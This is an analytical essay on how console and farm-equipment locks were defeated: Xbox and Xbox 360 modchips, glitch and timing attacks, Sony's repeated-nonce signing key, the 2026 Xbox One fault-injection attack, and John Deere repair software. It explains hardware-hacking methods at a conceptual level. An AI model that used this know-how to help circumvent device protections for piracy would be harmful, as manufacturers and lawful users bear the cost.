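Microsoft paid for a custom processor for the Xbox 360, released in November 2005. The first program the console ran was now stored inside the processor, so no one could read it by tapping the board. The processor also had room for strong cryptography and held a different secret key in each console, so reading one console's key no longer unlocked the rest. One-way fuses prevented a return to older software. A program called the hypervisor ran beneath the games and checked signatures before letting any code run, so a flaw in a game no longer gave an attacker control of the whole machine.

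The processor could verify the data on a disc, but an exact copy of a game contains the same data and the same valid signature as the original, so only the drive could tell whether the disc was genuine. Microsoft bought standard drives from several suppliers and had them fitted with special firmware. Each drive shared a secret key with its own console and used it to encrypt its report on whether the disc was genuine.

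One early drive stored this key unencrypted in a separate memory chip and did not check whether its firmware was genuine. Owners could copy the key and install firmware that reported every disc as an original. They still could not run their own programs, but they could play copied games, which was what many of them wanted.

Microsoft and its suppliers revised the drives repeatedly, and Harrison and colleagues record how each revision failed. One drive encrypted its firmware but had a factory mode in which anyone could replace it. Owners could get the keys from other drives by interrupting the power in a certain way. A later revision had no protection. In another, the designers used a wire inside the controller chip to prevent changes to the firmware, and owners drilled into the chip to cut the wire. Companies sold kits that guided the drill for beginners.

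Attackers who wanted to run their own software had to defeat the processor. They first managed this through a mistake in the hypervisor, which checked only the lower half of a 64-bit number and then used all of it. At first they exploited the mistake through the game *King Kong*, which they had to load each time. By November 2009 they had a more convenient method that used a few added components. It relied on a helper chip whose firmware carried no signature, and on a factory test connection that stayed active briefly during start-up. Microsoft fixed the hypervisor in an update, and the added components no longer worked on updated consoles.

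Some owners of updated consoles then used a timing flaw to restore the old software. The console protected its record of permitted versions with a secret code that it compared one byte at a time, stopping at the first wrong byte. A guess with the right first byte therefore took slightly longer to fail. If such a code were four bytes long, using these delays to find each byte in turn would cut the maximum number of guesses from 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, to 4 × 256, or 1,024. On the Xbox 360, a small computer attached to the board could find the real code in less than a day.

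In 2011, almost six years after the Xbox 360's launch, two developers known as GliGli and Tiros introduced a fault-injection attack that did not rely on the mistake in the hypervisor. Their modchip slowed the processor and then sent it a reset signal too short to restart it. If the signal arrived while the processor was comparing two hashes, the comparison wrongly returned a match, and the console ran unapproved software. The attack sometimes failed, but the modchip could repeat it. Prado says that the attack can be reproduced with cheap hardware and that Microsoft could not fix it through software.

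Microsoft tried to stop the attack by adding random delays and repeating the checks, but attackers found ways to reinstall earlier software that lacked these defenses. The modchip timed its signal using test signals that the processor produced during start-up. Microsoft removed the wires that carried these test signals across the board, but they were still present at the processor's edge, and a company was soon selling a plastic fitting that reached them.

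On the last board revision, Microsoft turned off the test signals inside the processor. It probably also made the processor ignore very short resets, though Harrison and colleagues call this speculation in their longer account and state it as fact in the published one. The improved processor also protected the disc drive, because an owner who controlled the earlier processor could read the drive's key from it and program a substitute drive. Microsoft and its suppliers had meanwhile designed a controller that verified its own firmware and kept its key secret. Harrison and colleagues report that experts widely regard these last consoles as secure against physical attacks, but this judgement does not cover software errors.

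### A review of more than fifty circuit-board attacks

Harrison and colleagues presented their review at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They had noticed that researchers developing sensors to detect altered circuit boards often cited modchips as a reason for the work but never examined how a modchip functioned. The review covers more than fifty real and proposed attacks. For each, they assessed whether ordinary measures such as signatures, encryption and authentication between chips could have stopped it. They assumed that the inside of a chip was safe and that everything else on the board was open to the attacker.

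The answers fall into six classes, which the table shows with an example of each.

| Class | What the designers failed to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check that stored code or data was genuine | The first Xbox's faulty check on its second program |
| 2 | Encrypt secrets that left a chip | The Xbox key that crossed the board |
| 3 | Authenticate a connected component | A replacement phone screen that secretly records touches |
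| 4 | Check that data entering a chip was unaltered | A fingerprint reader whose signals an attacker can replace |
| 5 | Restrict what an untrusted component could do | The Xbox 360 graphics chip's active test connection |
| 6 | Nothing, because such measures could not have helped | A USB device that destroys a computer with high voltage |

The review finds that most modchip attacks resulted from design and implementation mistakes in the first two Xbox generations. Nearly all belong to the first two classes. Felix Domke, a member of the Xbox Linux Project, checked the console sections of the longer version, which makes their technical detail somewhat more credible. The review analyses only Microsoft's consoles, so it does not classify attacks on the PlayStation.

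One could object that almost any attack looks avoidable afterwards. The review puts the reset attack in the first class, as a failure to check stored code, but the Xbox 360 did check the code, and a physical disturbance corrupted the result. The later boards support the review to some extent, because Microsoft ended the attack by changing the design. However, Microsoft learned which changes it needed only after years of public attacks.

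Some of these decisions were also deliberate savings rather than mistakes. Microsoft knew that the first Xbox's key would travel across the circuit board and accepted the risk to save money. It also left in place a factory feature for loading software from an external memory chip, because buying blank memory and programming it on the assembly line was cheaper than buying it already programmed. Modchip makers later used the same feature. A manufacturer under similar cost pressure could make similar choices even if it knew the Xbox's history.

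Harrison and colleagues also state that the latest consoles have no known modchip vulnerabilities. They wrote this before March 2026, when a researcher revealed a voltage-glitching attack on the original Xbox One. Schneier describes the attack in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

### From one laboratory to the repair shop

Few Xbox owners could have repeated Huang's work, but they didn't need to. Microsoft's lawyers called him after he posted the contents of the console's memory, and ZDNet's *Taking on Microsoft and the DMCA* says the law prevented him from sharing the keys. He described his method instead, and ZDNet says this description helped start a wave of Xbox hacking. Other people soon noticed that the console's integrity check did nothing.

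The first Xbox modchips needed 31 soldered wires, which limited them to skilled hobbyists and workshops. Designers then discovered the factory feature for external memory, which reduced the number of wires to nine. Some companies later sold chips with spring-loaded pins that pressed against the board and needed no solder. Steil says that installation took minutes. Each improvement let more people install a chip, though none required a new discovery about the console's secrets.

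People who could solder earned a side income by fitting modchips. The Hackaday writer recalls earning free pints this way. A reader says Xbox owners supplied the console, a new hard disk and the drinks, while he ordered cloned chips in packs of ten. Another reader found old delivery notes for blank PlayStation microcontrollers and worked out that he must have fitted well over 600. These are only recollections, but they suggest how modchips could reach people who had never opened a console.

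Dividing the work also made modchips cheap. If finding a flaw and designing the first chip takes $50,000 of skilled labour, spreading that cost over 100,000 chips adds 50 cents to the price of each. A cloner who copies the finished chip avoids even that cost. The manufacturer's best hope of raising the price is to change the hardware, as Microsoft did with successive Xbox 360 boards, so that someone has to pay to find a flaw again.

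### Lawsuits and online bans

Section 1201, the US ban on circumvention tools, influenced which flaws people looked for. According to Harrison and colleagues, some Xbox hackers feared that publishing anything that relied on Microsoft's key would break the law. The Linux group did not want the key in its freely available software either. They searched for ways to start the console without it and found several, including the fault involving Intel's processor. The threat of legal action delayed some releases but also encouraged people to find more flaws.

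Sellers were easier targets than researchers. In August 2007 US customs agents searched 32 homes and businesses in 16 states for modchips and similar devices. But the law differed between countries. In *Stevens v Sony* (2005), the High Court of Australia ruled in favour of a man who had sold and fitted PlayStation modchips. The court reasoned that Sony's region check did not prevent anyone from copying a game and only made the copy useless, so it was not the kind of protection that Australian law then covered.

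Legal action can close a shop and frighten its competitors, which raises prices and makes modchips harder to find. It has much less effect on a design that is already public. Even if a court had shut down every known PlayStation modchip seller after the release of the "Old Crow" code, a hobbyist could still have made a modchip from a blank microcontroller. No reliable sales figures exist, so it is hard to say how much the raids and lawsuits reduced the trade.

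Online services let manufacturers penalize owners of modified consoles without going to court. In November 2009 Microsoft banned modified Xbox 360s from Xbox Live, its online multiplayer service. Press estimates ran as high as a million consoles, but Microsoft gave no number. Owners could not undo the ban by altering their consoles, because Microsoft enforced it on its own servers.

A ban hurts some owners far more than others. Someone who has avoided spending $600 by copying ten $60 games may gladly give up online play, while someone who bought the console to play with friends loses most of its value. Owners of the later PlayStation 4 lose access to Sony's network if they unlock it, and Prado argues that for people who value online play, this loss outweighs any benefit of running unapproved software. The threat of a ban is weakest against owners who never need to connect the machine to the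 manufacturer's servers.

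## The PlayStation 3 and Xbox One, two consoles that held for years

Most console makers have faced a working bypass within about a year of launch. Sony's PlayStation 3, released in November 2006, went almost four years before anyone offered one. Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, went more than twelve years before a researcher took full control of it. The two consoles probably lasted for different reasons. Sony made a basic mistake in its use of cryptography, while nobody has publicly found a programming error in the most important part of Microsoft's lock.

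### Times to hack, from one day to four years

In 2007 Michael Steil of the Xbox Linux group presented a table showing how long various locked devices had lasted before being hacked. He presented it at the Chaos Communication Congress, a yearly hackers' conference in Germany, and updated it in *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010). The hacking group fail0verflow reused the table in *Console Hacking 2010*, its talk at the same conference in December 2010 (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). The main rows appear below, with the motive Steil gave for each hack. "Homebrew" means programs that hobbyists write for a device without the manufacturer's approval.

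| Device | Released | Time to hack | Motive, according to Steil |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPad | 2010 | 1 day | Homebrew |
| iPhone | 2007 | 11 days | Homebrew, use on other phone networks |
| Apple TV | 2007 | 2 weeks | Linux |
| Nintendo Wii | 2006 | 1 month | Linux |
| Sony PSP | 2004 | 2 months | Homebrew |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | Linux, homebrew |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | Homebrew |
| Nintendo GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | Homebrew |
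| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Linux, homebrew |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Piracy, homebrew |

Steil counted a device as hacked once outsiders could run their own code on it, so methods that only let owners play copied games were excluded. His figure of twelve months for the Xbox 360 therefore refers to the flaw in its hypervisor. Felix Domke, who found that flaw, confirmed in a comment under the post that Steil had left out the separate 2006 attack on the disc drive.

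The figures are approximate. Steil lists four months for the first Xbox, but Huang published his method only after six and a half months, and Steil does not explain in the post which event he counted.

The table also shows little about how many owners used each hack. The Wii's locks held for only a month, but bushing and colleagues reported that three years later about one million people used their Homebrew Channel, a program for starting unapproved software. Nintendo had sold 73 million consoles by then, so this was about 1.4% of them. The share of unlocked consoles was probably higher, because some owners only fitted chips that played copied games.

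Steil found that devices with better security generally took longer to hack. He also noticed that hackers broke newer devices faster, probably because more people had taken up hacking. They broke the iPad in a single day, but that may have more to do with its resemblance to the iPhone, which people had been attacking for three years.

The GameCube and the PlayStation 3 did not fit the general pattern. The GameCube had weak security but lasted a year because, according to Steil, most hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, which came out at about the same time.

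### Linux by permission

Sony sold the PlayStation 3 with a feature called Other OS, which let owners install Linux, and it sponsored a version of Linux for the console. Linux could not use all of the hardware, in particular the 3D graphics, but Steil argues that it was enough to satisfy the people who would otherwise have attacked the lock. One reader of his post, for instance, wanted several consoles as a cheap home supercomputer and had no need to break anything.

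In September 2009 Sony released a slimmer PlayStation 3 without Other OS. In April 2010 an update removed the feature from older consoles too, and owners who refused the update lost access to online services. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that some US owners began a class action, and that Amazon reportedly gave some buyers partial refunds.

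In January 2010 George Hotz, who had earlier worked on unlocking the iPhone, broke into the PlayStation 3's hypervisor, but this did not lead to a working bypass. In August an Australian company announced PSJailbreak, a USB device that let owners run copied games and homebrew. It was the first bypass by Steil's definition and was also usable by owners, three years and nine months after the console's launch. Programmers soon copied the method onto other devices. Sony blocked it with an update, but owners used a leaked Sony repair program to return to older firmware. In December fail0verflow announced that it could calculate Sony's private key.

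When fail0verflow showed Steil's table that month, it changed the PlayStation 3's entry from "not yet" to "4 years", then added that the console had been hacked 12 months after Sony closed it. PSJailbreak came about 11 months after the slim model. Counted from the slim model's release, the PlayStation 3 lasted no longer than the Xbox 360 or the GameCube. Steil says the console might never have been hacked if Sony had kept Other OS.

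One console is too little evidence that letting owners run Linux protects a lock. Sony had not yet taken Linux away from existing owners when Hotz broke into the hypervisor; it did so in April 2010. Other OS, the feature that let owners run Linux, gave them less reason to break the lock, but Hotz also used it to carry out the attack.

The quality of the lock is better evidence for Steil's view. The PlayStation 3's protections included encrypted storage, keys unique to each console and a separate security processor. But bushing and colleagues point out that its hypervisor, unlike the Xbox 360's, did not enforce the rule that only approved code could run. PSJailbreak took over the PlayStation 3's operating system and could then start copied games without defeating the hypervisor or the security processor. If many skilled people had been looking for such a gap since 2006, one of them would probably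 have found it well before 2010.

### The number Sony repeated

Sony's method of signing programs depended on two secret numbers, a private key that stayed the same and a second number that the signer was supposed to choose at random for each signature. Each signature gives an outsider one equation containing both numbers, which isn't enough to solve for either. If the second number is new each time, every further signature adds another unknown along with another equation, so the outsider still can't work out the key.

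Sony used the same "random" number again and again. Two signatures then provided two equations with the same two unknowns. In a much simplified example, let *x* be the private key and *y* the supposedly random number:

- First signature: *x* + *y* = 10
- Second signature: *x* + 2*y* = 17

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives *y* = 7, so *x* = 3. The real equations use enormous numbers and a different kind of arithmetic, but two signatures were enough to solve them too.

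Fail0verflow first had to use other flaws to decrypt Sony's software and reach the signatures. The signature method itself was sound, but the signatures on Sony's own programs revealed enough to calculate its key. Anyone who did so could sign programs that the console would accept, without opening a chip or stealing anything from Sony.

Sony could not easily replace the key. If consoles stopped accepting signatures made with the old one, they would also reject games that customers already owned. Sony could have compiled a list of every legitimate older program, but GamesIndustry.biz calls this an enormous job and says hackers could have edited the list. Sony could fix the flaw behind PSJailbreak within weeks, but the repeated number compromised every console Sony had sold.

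### Were the hackers hobbyists or pirates?

Steil claimed that nobody had hacked any device in his 2007 table in order to play copied games, and that piracy was a side effect. Several readers found this absurd. One asked whether teams that spend thousands of dollars on a modchip and sell it for $150 really expect to make their money from hobbyists. The same reader later admitted writing a console hack for piracy and adding anti-piracy features only for legal cover.

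Domke replied that the people who first break a system are usually not interested in selling anything, and that companies turn their work into products later. Few investors would fund the search for flaws, because nobody can know in advance whether it will succeed. He accepted some exceptions, including PSJailbreak and the attack on the Xbox 360's disc drive. But he pointed out that a free version of PSJailbreak already let people copy games, and that hackers were still working on the PlayStation 3 because they wanted Linux back. A manufacturer that permits homebrew avoids much of what he called this "hack momentum". He also expected the hackers to destroy the rest of the console's security along the way, and fail0verflow more or less did so.

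Steil, Domke and fail0verflow were all on the hobbyist side and had good reason to distance themselves from piracy, but some of the best evidence against a purely hobbyist motive comes from them. In *Console Hacking 2015*, fail0verflow recalls that practically everyone who used its PlayStation 3 work wanted copied games. Huang saw something similar on the Xbox 360. After Domke's flaw became public in February 2007, owners could run homebrew by not installing the latest update. In *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* (Huang, 2007), he writes that the modest response suggested most owners didn't care about homebrew, since they could already copy games.

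The two sides were partly talking about different people. Thousands of owners may want free games, but only a few people can find a flaw in a hypervisor, and a manufacturer gains a good deal of time if those few have no reason to look. The PlayStation 3 also shows the limits of this protection, because a company selling to pirates produced the first working bypass, although Steil thinks Hotz's earlier attempt may have helped the company.

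### Designing the Xbox One around a hostile owner

Tony Chen, who began working on Xbox security at Microsoft in 2011, described the Xbox One's design in public talks in 2019. He started from the assumption that the owner controls the console, can connect equipment to any pin on any chip, and can replace any component with a device that imitates it, according to *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019) by 3mdeb, a firmware company that attended one of the talks.

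The Xbox One's designers trusted only the processor chip, because its 28-nanometre circuits were too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable cost. The console had to treat anything from outside the chip as possibly false. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) lists the hard drive, the flash memory that holds the firmware, and even the main memory that the processor uses while it runs as untrusted. The optical drive was untrusted too, which mattered because the drive had been the easiest way to play copied games on the Xbox 360.

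Chen did not try to stop every attack. According to 3mdeb, Microsoft's standard was that modifying a console to play copied games should cost more than ten games, or about $600 at $60 each. Someone who would otherwise buy forty games could still save $1,800 by paying $600 for a modification, but most owners buy far fewer games, and a pirate also risks losing access to online play.

The $600 is the cost per modified console and excludes the cost of finding a flaw. A lock fails Chen's standard if an attacker spends $1 million finding a flaw and then sells a $20 device that exploits it. If every console requires $5,000 of laboratory work, the standard is met even though specialists can break the lock.

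3mdeb cites Chen's example of such laboratory work, in which a group bought several consoles and scraped away a chip layer by layer to work out where to drill into it. 3mdeb says the group broke the security features, but Chen's own summary says hackers had not cracked the console to enable piracy. Both statements can be true, since few players would pay for that sort of work.

Microsoft also prepared for mistakes in its own software. A separate security processor checks each stage of start-up, and each secret key is available only during the stage that needs it. Each layer of the console's software has its own protections, and the keys change between versions. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a summary of a conference talk by the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen, explains that breaking one version does not let an attacker decrypt or run later ones. Microsoft could therefore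 respond to most flaws with an update, and its servers could reject consoles that had not installed it.

Updates could not change the Xbox One's root of trust, a small boot program fixed in the security processor. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* gives its size as about 19 kilobytes of instructions. It is nearly forty times the size of the first Xbox's secret program, but still short enough for people to review very carefully.

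Mike Hearn summarized Gaasedelen's talk in a comment on crtasm's Hacker News thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026). According to Hearn, Microsoft wrote the boot program itself instead of taking code from a supplier, and it contains no known bugs. The designers expected glitching, which had defeated the Xbox 360. They added random pauses so that an attacker could not easily tell which instruction the chip had reached, and they turned off the signals that usually report progress. Further checks detected skipped steps, and the program ran some of its code with restricted access to memory.

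### Developer mode

Huang and Domke had visited Microsoft in 2007 and discussed homebrew at length with its security architects. Huang recounts that they suggested separating piracy protection from the restriction on who could write programs, so that Microsoft could allow homebrew without also allowing copied games. He warned that without an official way to run homebrew, people would attack every new console until they found their own.

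On 30 March 2016 Microsoft announced a developer mode that turned an ordinary Xbox One into a machine for writing and testing software, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xbox Dev Mode turns your retail Xbox One into a dev kit* (2016). A post on the technology forum HEXUS gives the price of the necessary account as $19. Hobbyists on the forum wanted to run emulators, programs that imitate older consoles, which had been a common reason for unlocking the first Xbox.

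One commenter in crtasm's thread recalls a Microsoft developer describing developer mode as a deliberate way to keep hobbyists and pirates from working together. That explanation fits the weakness Steil saw in the first Xbox, where a single lock gave both groups the same target. A hobbyist can use developer mode without finding any flaw that a pirate could reuse.

Developer mode's limits may have left some hobbyists unsatisfied. Another commenter, who would have preferred a hack, complains that the mode allowed programs only part of the console's memory, required government identification and did not work on consoles that Microsoft had banned.

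### The 2026 demonstration

Gaasedelen presented his attack, which he named Bliss, at the RE//verse conference in March 2026, twelve years and four months after the console's launch. The attack, a form of fault injection, briefly disturbs the security processor's power supply twice during start-up. The first disturbance makes the boot program skip the step that restricts access to memory. The second, slightly later, makes it run instructions the attacker supplied. Both happen before the console checks any signatures.

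Semiconductor Engineering reports that each disturbance works about 1% of the time, so both succeed in roughly one attempt in 10,000. If each attempt took one second, an attacker would need nearly three hours on average to start the console with unapproved code. Preparing the attack takes much longer, because finding the right timing can require millions of restarts. A million restarts would take almost twelve days at that speed, and the attacker must also work out what the chip is doing from almost no outward signs.

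The attack gives control of every level of the console's software and can decrypt its games and firmware, according to Schneier. Microsoft can't fix the flaw with an update. The attack works only on the original 2013 model, and TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) says it does not affect the later Xbox One S or One X. Commenters who watched the talk say Microsoft had not finished debugging some of its protection against glitching when the first consoles shipped, and turned it on in later ones. Weston's Microsoft slides, *Hardening With Hardware* (2018), list glitch protection among the One X's features.

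The twelve-year figure depends somewhat on what counts as a bypass. Other people had already decrypted some Xbox One games and published an exploit that ran unapproved code in a restricted part of the system. A programmer who worked on that exploit says in crtasm's thread that it was not a proper hack, because it did not reach the main operating system. The exploit might still count under Steil's definition, which required only that outsiders could run their own code.

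Gaasedelen's method is far from a usable bypass. Semiconductor Engineering considers it too difficult for most development teams to replicate, and TechSpot (2026) describes a modchip only as a possibility. Hearn thinks someone could build one, though it might make the console slow to start. The maker would have to sell it illegally, for a console that Microsoft stopped producing in 2020. Even if the modchip hid everything else, Microsoft's servers could still recognise a connected console as a 2013 model, so the owner might lose online play.

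The Xbox One's lock had served Microsoft's purpose well before March 2026. By then, the console's successor had been on sale for more than five years, and few people were still buying new games for the older machine.

### Why did it take twelve years?

How long a lock lasts depends on how much work it takes to break and how many people are trying. Suppose a flaw takes 10,000 hours of skilled work to find. Twenty people, each working ten hours a week for fifty weeks a year, will find it in one year, while two people at the same pace will need ten. Nobody has counted the hours that hackers spent on the Xbox One. Some commenters describe a constant effort lasting thirteen years, while others say hardly anyone cared enough to try.

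People who doubt that hackers tried hard to break the Xbox One often point to PC games. Most Xbox One games also came out for the PC, frequently in better versions, and PCs have no comparable lock. One commenter in crtasm's thread could name only a few exceptions, including *Halo 5*. Pirates, hobbyists and people who preserve old games could do what they wanted on a PC. This probably reduced interest in hacking the console, but it would have mattered less to owners without a PC that could run the games. The comments describe the catalogue as of 2026 and don't show how much of it was available on PCs in the console's first years.

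Developer mode can't explain those first years either, because Microsoft introduced it more than two years after launch. By then fail0verflow had already run Linux on the PlayStation 4, which Sony released in the same month as the Xbox One. The group showed this at the end of 2015 and noted that other teams had also gained control of the core of the PlayStation 4's operating system. This seems to conflict with Chen's 2019 claim that both consoles had lasted nearly six years without a crack, though he may have meant only cracks that led to piracy or cheating.

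Comparison with the PlayStation 4 makes better design the most likely reason the Xbox One held in its early years. At the end of 2015, neither console officially let owners run Linux or homebrew as the early PlayStation 3 had, yet only the PlayStation 4 had been hacked. Fail0verflow described the PlayStation 4's security as simple, with many places to attack and poor separation between them, and said hackers had little need for hardware attacks. Gaasedelen had to induce two precise faults in an Xbox One chip built to resist them. Hackers may also have preferred the PlayStation 4 for its games, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effect of design.

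From 2016 onwards, developer mode and the console's growing age probably also helped, but they did not remove every motive for hacking it. OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”, Has Finally* (2026) reports that Gaasedelen called hacking a new console a "rite of passage", and suggests that Microsoft's boasts about the lock provoked hackers. Being the first to break a console widely called unhackable brings more prestige, even if nobody wants to copy its games.

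Microsoft now seems inclined to permit more modification. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins* (Barr, 2026) reports that its Xbox division set up a group called Xbox Labs in October 2026 and is embracing AI-assisted changes to games and consoles. According to Barr, AI tools are helping people with little expertise modify games and get around console restrictions. With such tools, searching for software flaws could take much less effort than it did in 2013. They would help less with an attack like Gaasedelen's, where someone still has to wire up a console and restart it many thousands of times.

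## Software locks on John Deere tractors

Deere & Company, the American maker of John Deere farm equipment, builds several small computers into each modern tractor or combine harvester. These computers control the engine, the transmission and other parts, and they accept certain commands only from Deere's own repair software. Most farmers who want to get past this lock are trying to make a broken machine work again, often with a crop waiting in the field, whereas people who unlock a console usually want it to do something new.

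### Repairs that need the dealer's software

If the computer that controls a tractor's transmission fails, an independent mechanic can bolt in a replacement, but the new part may not work until someone uses a laptop to load Deere's software onto it and "pair" it with that tractor. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, Deere makes the only tools that can perform every electronic repair on its equipment, and for years it supplied them only to authorised dealers.

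Dealers also used these tools to read and clear fault codes, which the machine stores when a sensor detects a problem, and to restart machines that had cut their own power after an emissions fault. Deere sold owners a more limited version of the dealers' program, Service ADVISOR, under the name Customer Service ADVISOR, and cited it as proof of its commitment to self-repair, according to AgWeb's *FTC Files Right to Repair Lawsuit, John Deere Issues Statement* (2025). A farmer with the limited version could learn much about a fault and still have to call the dealer to finish the repair.

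### What a breakdown at harvest costs

In March 2017 Jason Koebler of the technology site Motherboard quoted a repair advocate who said Deere charged $230, plus $130 an hour, for a technician to drive out and authorise a part. Taking the machine to the dealer could cost more. *Claiming “Right to Repair,” Farmers Hack Their John Deere Tractors* (Today's General Counsel, 2018) quoted a farmer who said just getting a combine onto a truck cost $1,000.

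Waiting for a dealer's technician can cost a farmer far more than the technician's bill. For example, a combine might fail with 300 acres of ripe corn left to harvest, worth $216,000 at 180 bushels an acre and $4 a bushel. An independent mechanic fits the new part the same afternoon, but the farmer must wait three days for the dealer's technician, whose three-hour visit costs $620. If a storm flattened some of the corn during the wait and the farmer lost 5% of the crop, that would cost another $10,800. Even if the chance of such a storm were only one in five, the expected loss would be $2,160, more than three times the technician's bill.

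In 2023 U.S. PIRG, a consumer group that campaigns for repair rights, estimated that repair restrictions cost the average farmer $3,348 a year in downtime. It based this estimate on a survey of only 53 farmers, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

Deere agreed to pay $99 million to settle the farmers' lawsuit. A court document puts this at between 26% and 53% of the overcharges, according to a news report quoted in Tsai's *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (2026), so the total overcharge on the repairs themselves would be roughly $187 million to $381 million. Farm Action's *John Deere Settlement* (2026) says that more than 200,000 farmers and other owners can claim for repairs made over a little more than eight years. The average overcharge would then be at most about $1,900 per owner, or $230 a year.

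So for an average owner, the dealer's extra charges were a fairly weak reason to defeat the lock. The risk of losing several days at harvest was a much stronger one, and it meant farmers needed a bypass that would work within hours of a breakdown. That ruled out any method that involved weeks of laboratory work.

Some farmers did not need a bypass. Craig Hickman, a New Zealand dairy farmer with a 15-year-old John Deere, told iTnews (*Oh Deere*) that he used the local dealer and had never had to think about hacking the tractor. *Hacker Gains Access To Tractor Diagnostics With New John Deere Jailbreak* (Day, 2022) reports that others bought older equipment to avoid the software.

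### Unauthorised copies of the dealers' program

Koebler reported that American farmers were getting past the lock with copies of Deere's repair software that programmers in Eastern Europe had altered to run without Deere's permission. A farmer with a copy did not have to find a flaw in the tractor, because the tractor responded to the software whether or not the laptop running it belonged to a dealer.

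Deere had assumed that Service ADVISOR, which dealerships across the world used every day, would not spread beyond them. Sony's repair program for the PlayStation 3 and Nvidia's unrestricted driver had become public in much the same way. Nvidia could withdraw its driver because nobody outside the company depended on it, but withdrawing Service ADVISOR would have stopped Deere's dealers from repairing tractors.

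Nobody has published a reliable count of the copies. Day describes hacks that give access to repair functions as popular, and Hackaday (2022) reports that until then, efforts to get around Deere's restrictions had relied on altered versions of its software. The time to usable bypass can't be measured meaningfully either, because Deere added computers to its machines over decades and the lock has no single launch date. The copies were usable by 2017, when farmers without specialist knowledge were repairing machines with them.

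A farmer using a copied program may discover its problems only during a breakdown. The copy can be too old for a new model, or a stranger may have added something harmful to it, as the fake Nvidia unlock showed. A manufacturer can also move some functions onto its own servers and require a login, which works like a console maker's ban on modified machines. The login requirement also hinders honest users, because a technician in a remote field may have no internet connection.

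### Sick Codes and the tractor displays

An Australian security researcher known as Sick Codes took full control of two of Deere's touchscreen displays, the 2630 and the 4240, which farmers use in many models of tractor. He demonstrated this in August 2022 at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, by playing a version of the 1990s video game *Doom* set in a cornfield on one of the displays.

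He had worked on several displays over several months, and iTnews reports that he spent thousands of dollars of his own money on them. The Autopian, a motoring website, puts the price of a used 2630 at around $10,000. One of the display's checks for an authorised dealer was very weak. Once he got past it, he could read more than 1.5 gigabytes of records meant to help dealers diagnose faults, according to the trade magazine Farm Equipment. To get complete control, he had to open the displays and solder components onto their circuit boards, which was slow and hard to get right.

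He could then run any command on the display, change the records stored there, and send and receive messages on the network that connects the tractor's computers. The evidence doesn't show that he could take control of whole tractors, as some news reports concluded. He had removed the displays from their machines and worked on them in a laboratory, and Hackaday could not tell whether he had opened a way into "the tractor's brain" or only into its interface. A computer that controls the engine may reject a command from the display, or may need information that the display does not hold. iFixit's *Playing Doom on a John Deere (And Why It Matters)* welcomed the demonstration but described it as a long way from replacing the software on a working combine. For comparison, it cited two researchers who took over a Jeep remotely in 2015 after more than a year of work on an actual vehicle.

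Deere replied that Sick Codes had needed prolonged physical access, taken a product apart and reverse-engineered its software. The company also said that no customer's or dealer's equipment, networks or data had been at risk. This reply addresses the fear that a stranger could attack a tractor over the internet, but not the possibility that owners could defeat the locks, since they already have physical access.

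Sick Codes thought that someone could build a tool to make the attack easier, but no such product appears to have reached farmers. They had little reason to wait for one, because they could already make repairs with the copied dealer software, without risking a display worth thousands of dollars. The demonstration was a first bypass for the displays, but farmers had already had a usable bypass for the tractor, based on a different weakness, for at least five years.

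It may still have helped farmers by drawing attention to their complaint. Quartz quotes Sick Codes as wanting them to know "there's someone in their corner".

### Deere's reasons for the locks

Deere has said that it supports repair but opposes letting owners modify the software, because a modified machine might be unsafe or pollute more than the law allows. A large combine can injure people if its controls malfunction. The Autopian answers that farmers are asking for diagnostic tools to restore machines to their factory condition, and that very few repairs involve safety or emissions equipment.

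That is a good answer to a ban on repair, but it does not remove Deere's concern. Software that can reprogram an engine computer might also load a version that increases the engine's power, and some farmers do pay for equipment that disables emissions controls. The Conversation mentions both repair and retuning in its description of what Sick Codes had made possible. A manufacturer can partly separate the two uses by providing a tool that installs only its own approved software.

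The locks may also deter thieves, because a stolen tractor is harder to sell if it needs a dealer's permission to run. Repair advocates reply that a manufacturer could check proof of ownership before unlocking a machine, without forcing the owner to buy the repair from a dealer.

Remote attack is a more serious worry, because modern tractors connect to mobile phone networks and an attacker who disabled thousands of them at harvest could threaten the food supply. But a lock against the owner does not necessarily keep out a remote attacker. Kyle Wiens, head of the repair company iFixit, pointed out after the DEF CON talk that the displays ran old software without security fixes. Sick Codes had presented other flaws in Deere's systems in 2021, and Deere fixed some of them after he made them public. He called Deere the leading company in agricultural security and said he was "still hacking them".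 In July 2022 Deere invited 20 college students to look for weaknesses in a tractor, which suggests it also saw some value in outside inspection.

### Permission to repair

Meanwhile, farmers and their allies were trying to change the rules that protected the lock. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that Deere used copyright law to keep control of repairs. In 2015 the Librarian of Congress first exempted farm vehicles from the ban on circumventing software locks, and in 2018 a revised exemption let owners have someone else do the work. The current exemption runs until October 2027, but it does not require Deere to supply the software.

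In January 2023 Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farmers' organisation. Deere promised to give owners and independent mechanics access to manuals and diagnostic tools on fair and reasonable terms. In return, the federation agreed to encourage its state branches not to support repair laws that went further. Critics objected that farmers could not enforce the promise and were giving up their best chance of getting an enforceable one.

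Colorado passed such a law a few months later. Since January 2024 it has required farm equipment manufacturers to provide owners and independent mechanics with parts, software and manuals. By 2025 legislators in all fifty states had introduced repair bills, though many concerned phones or other consumer goods and most did not become law.

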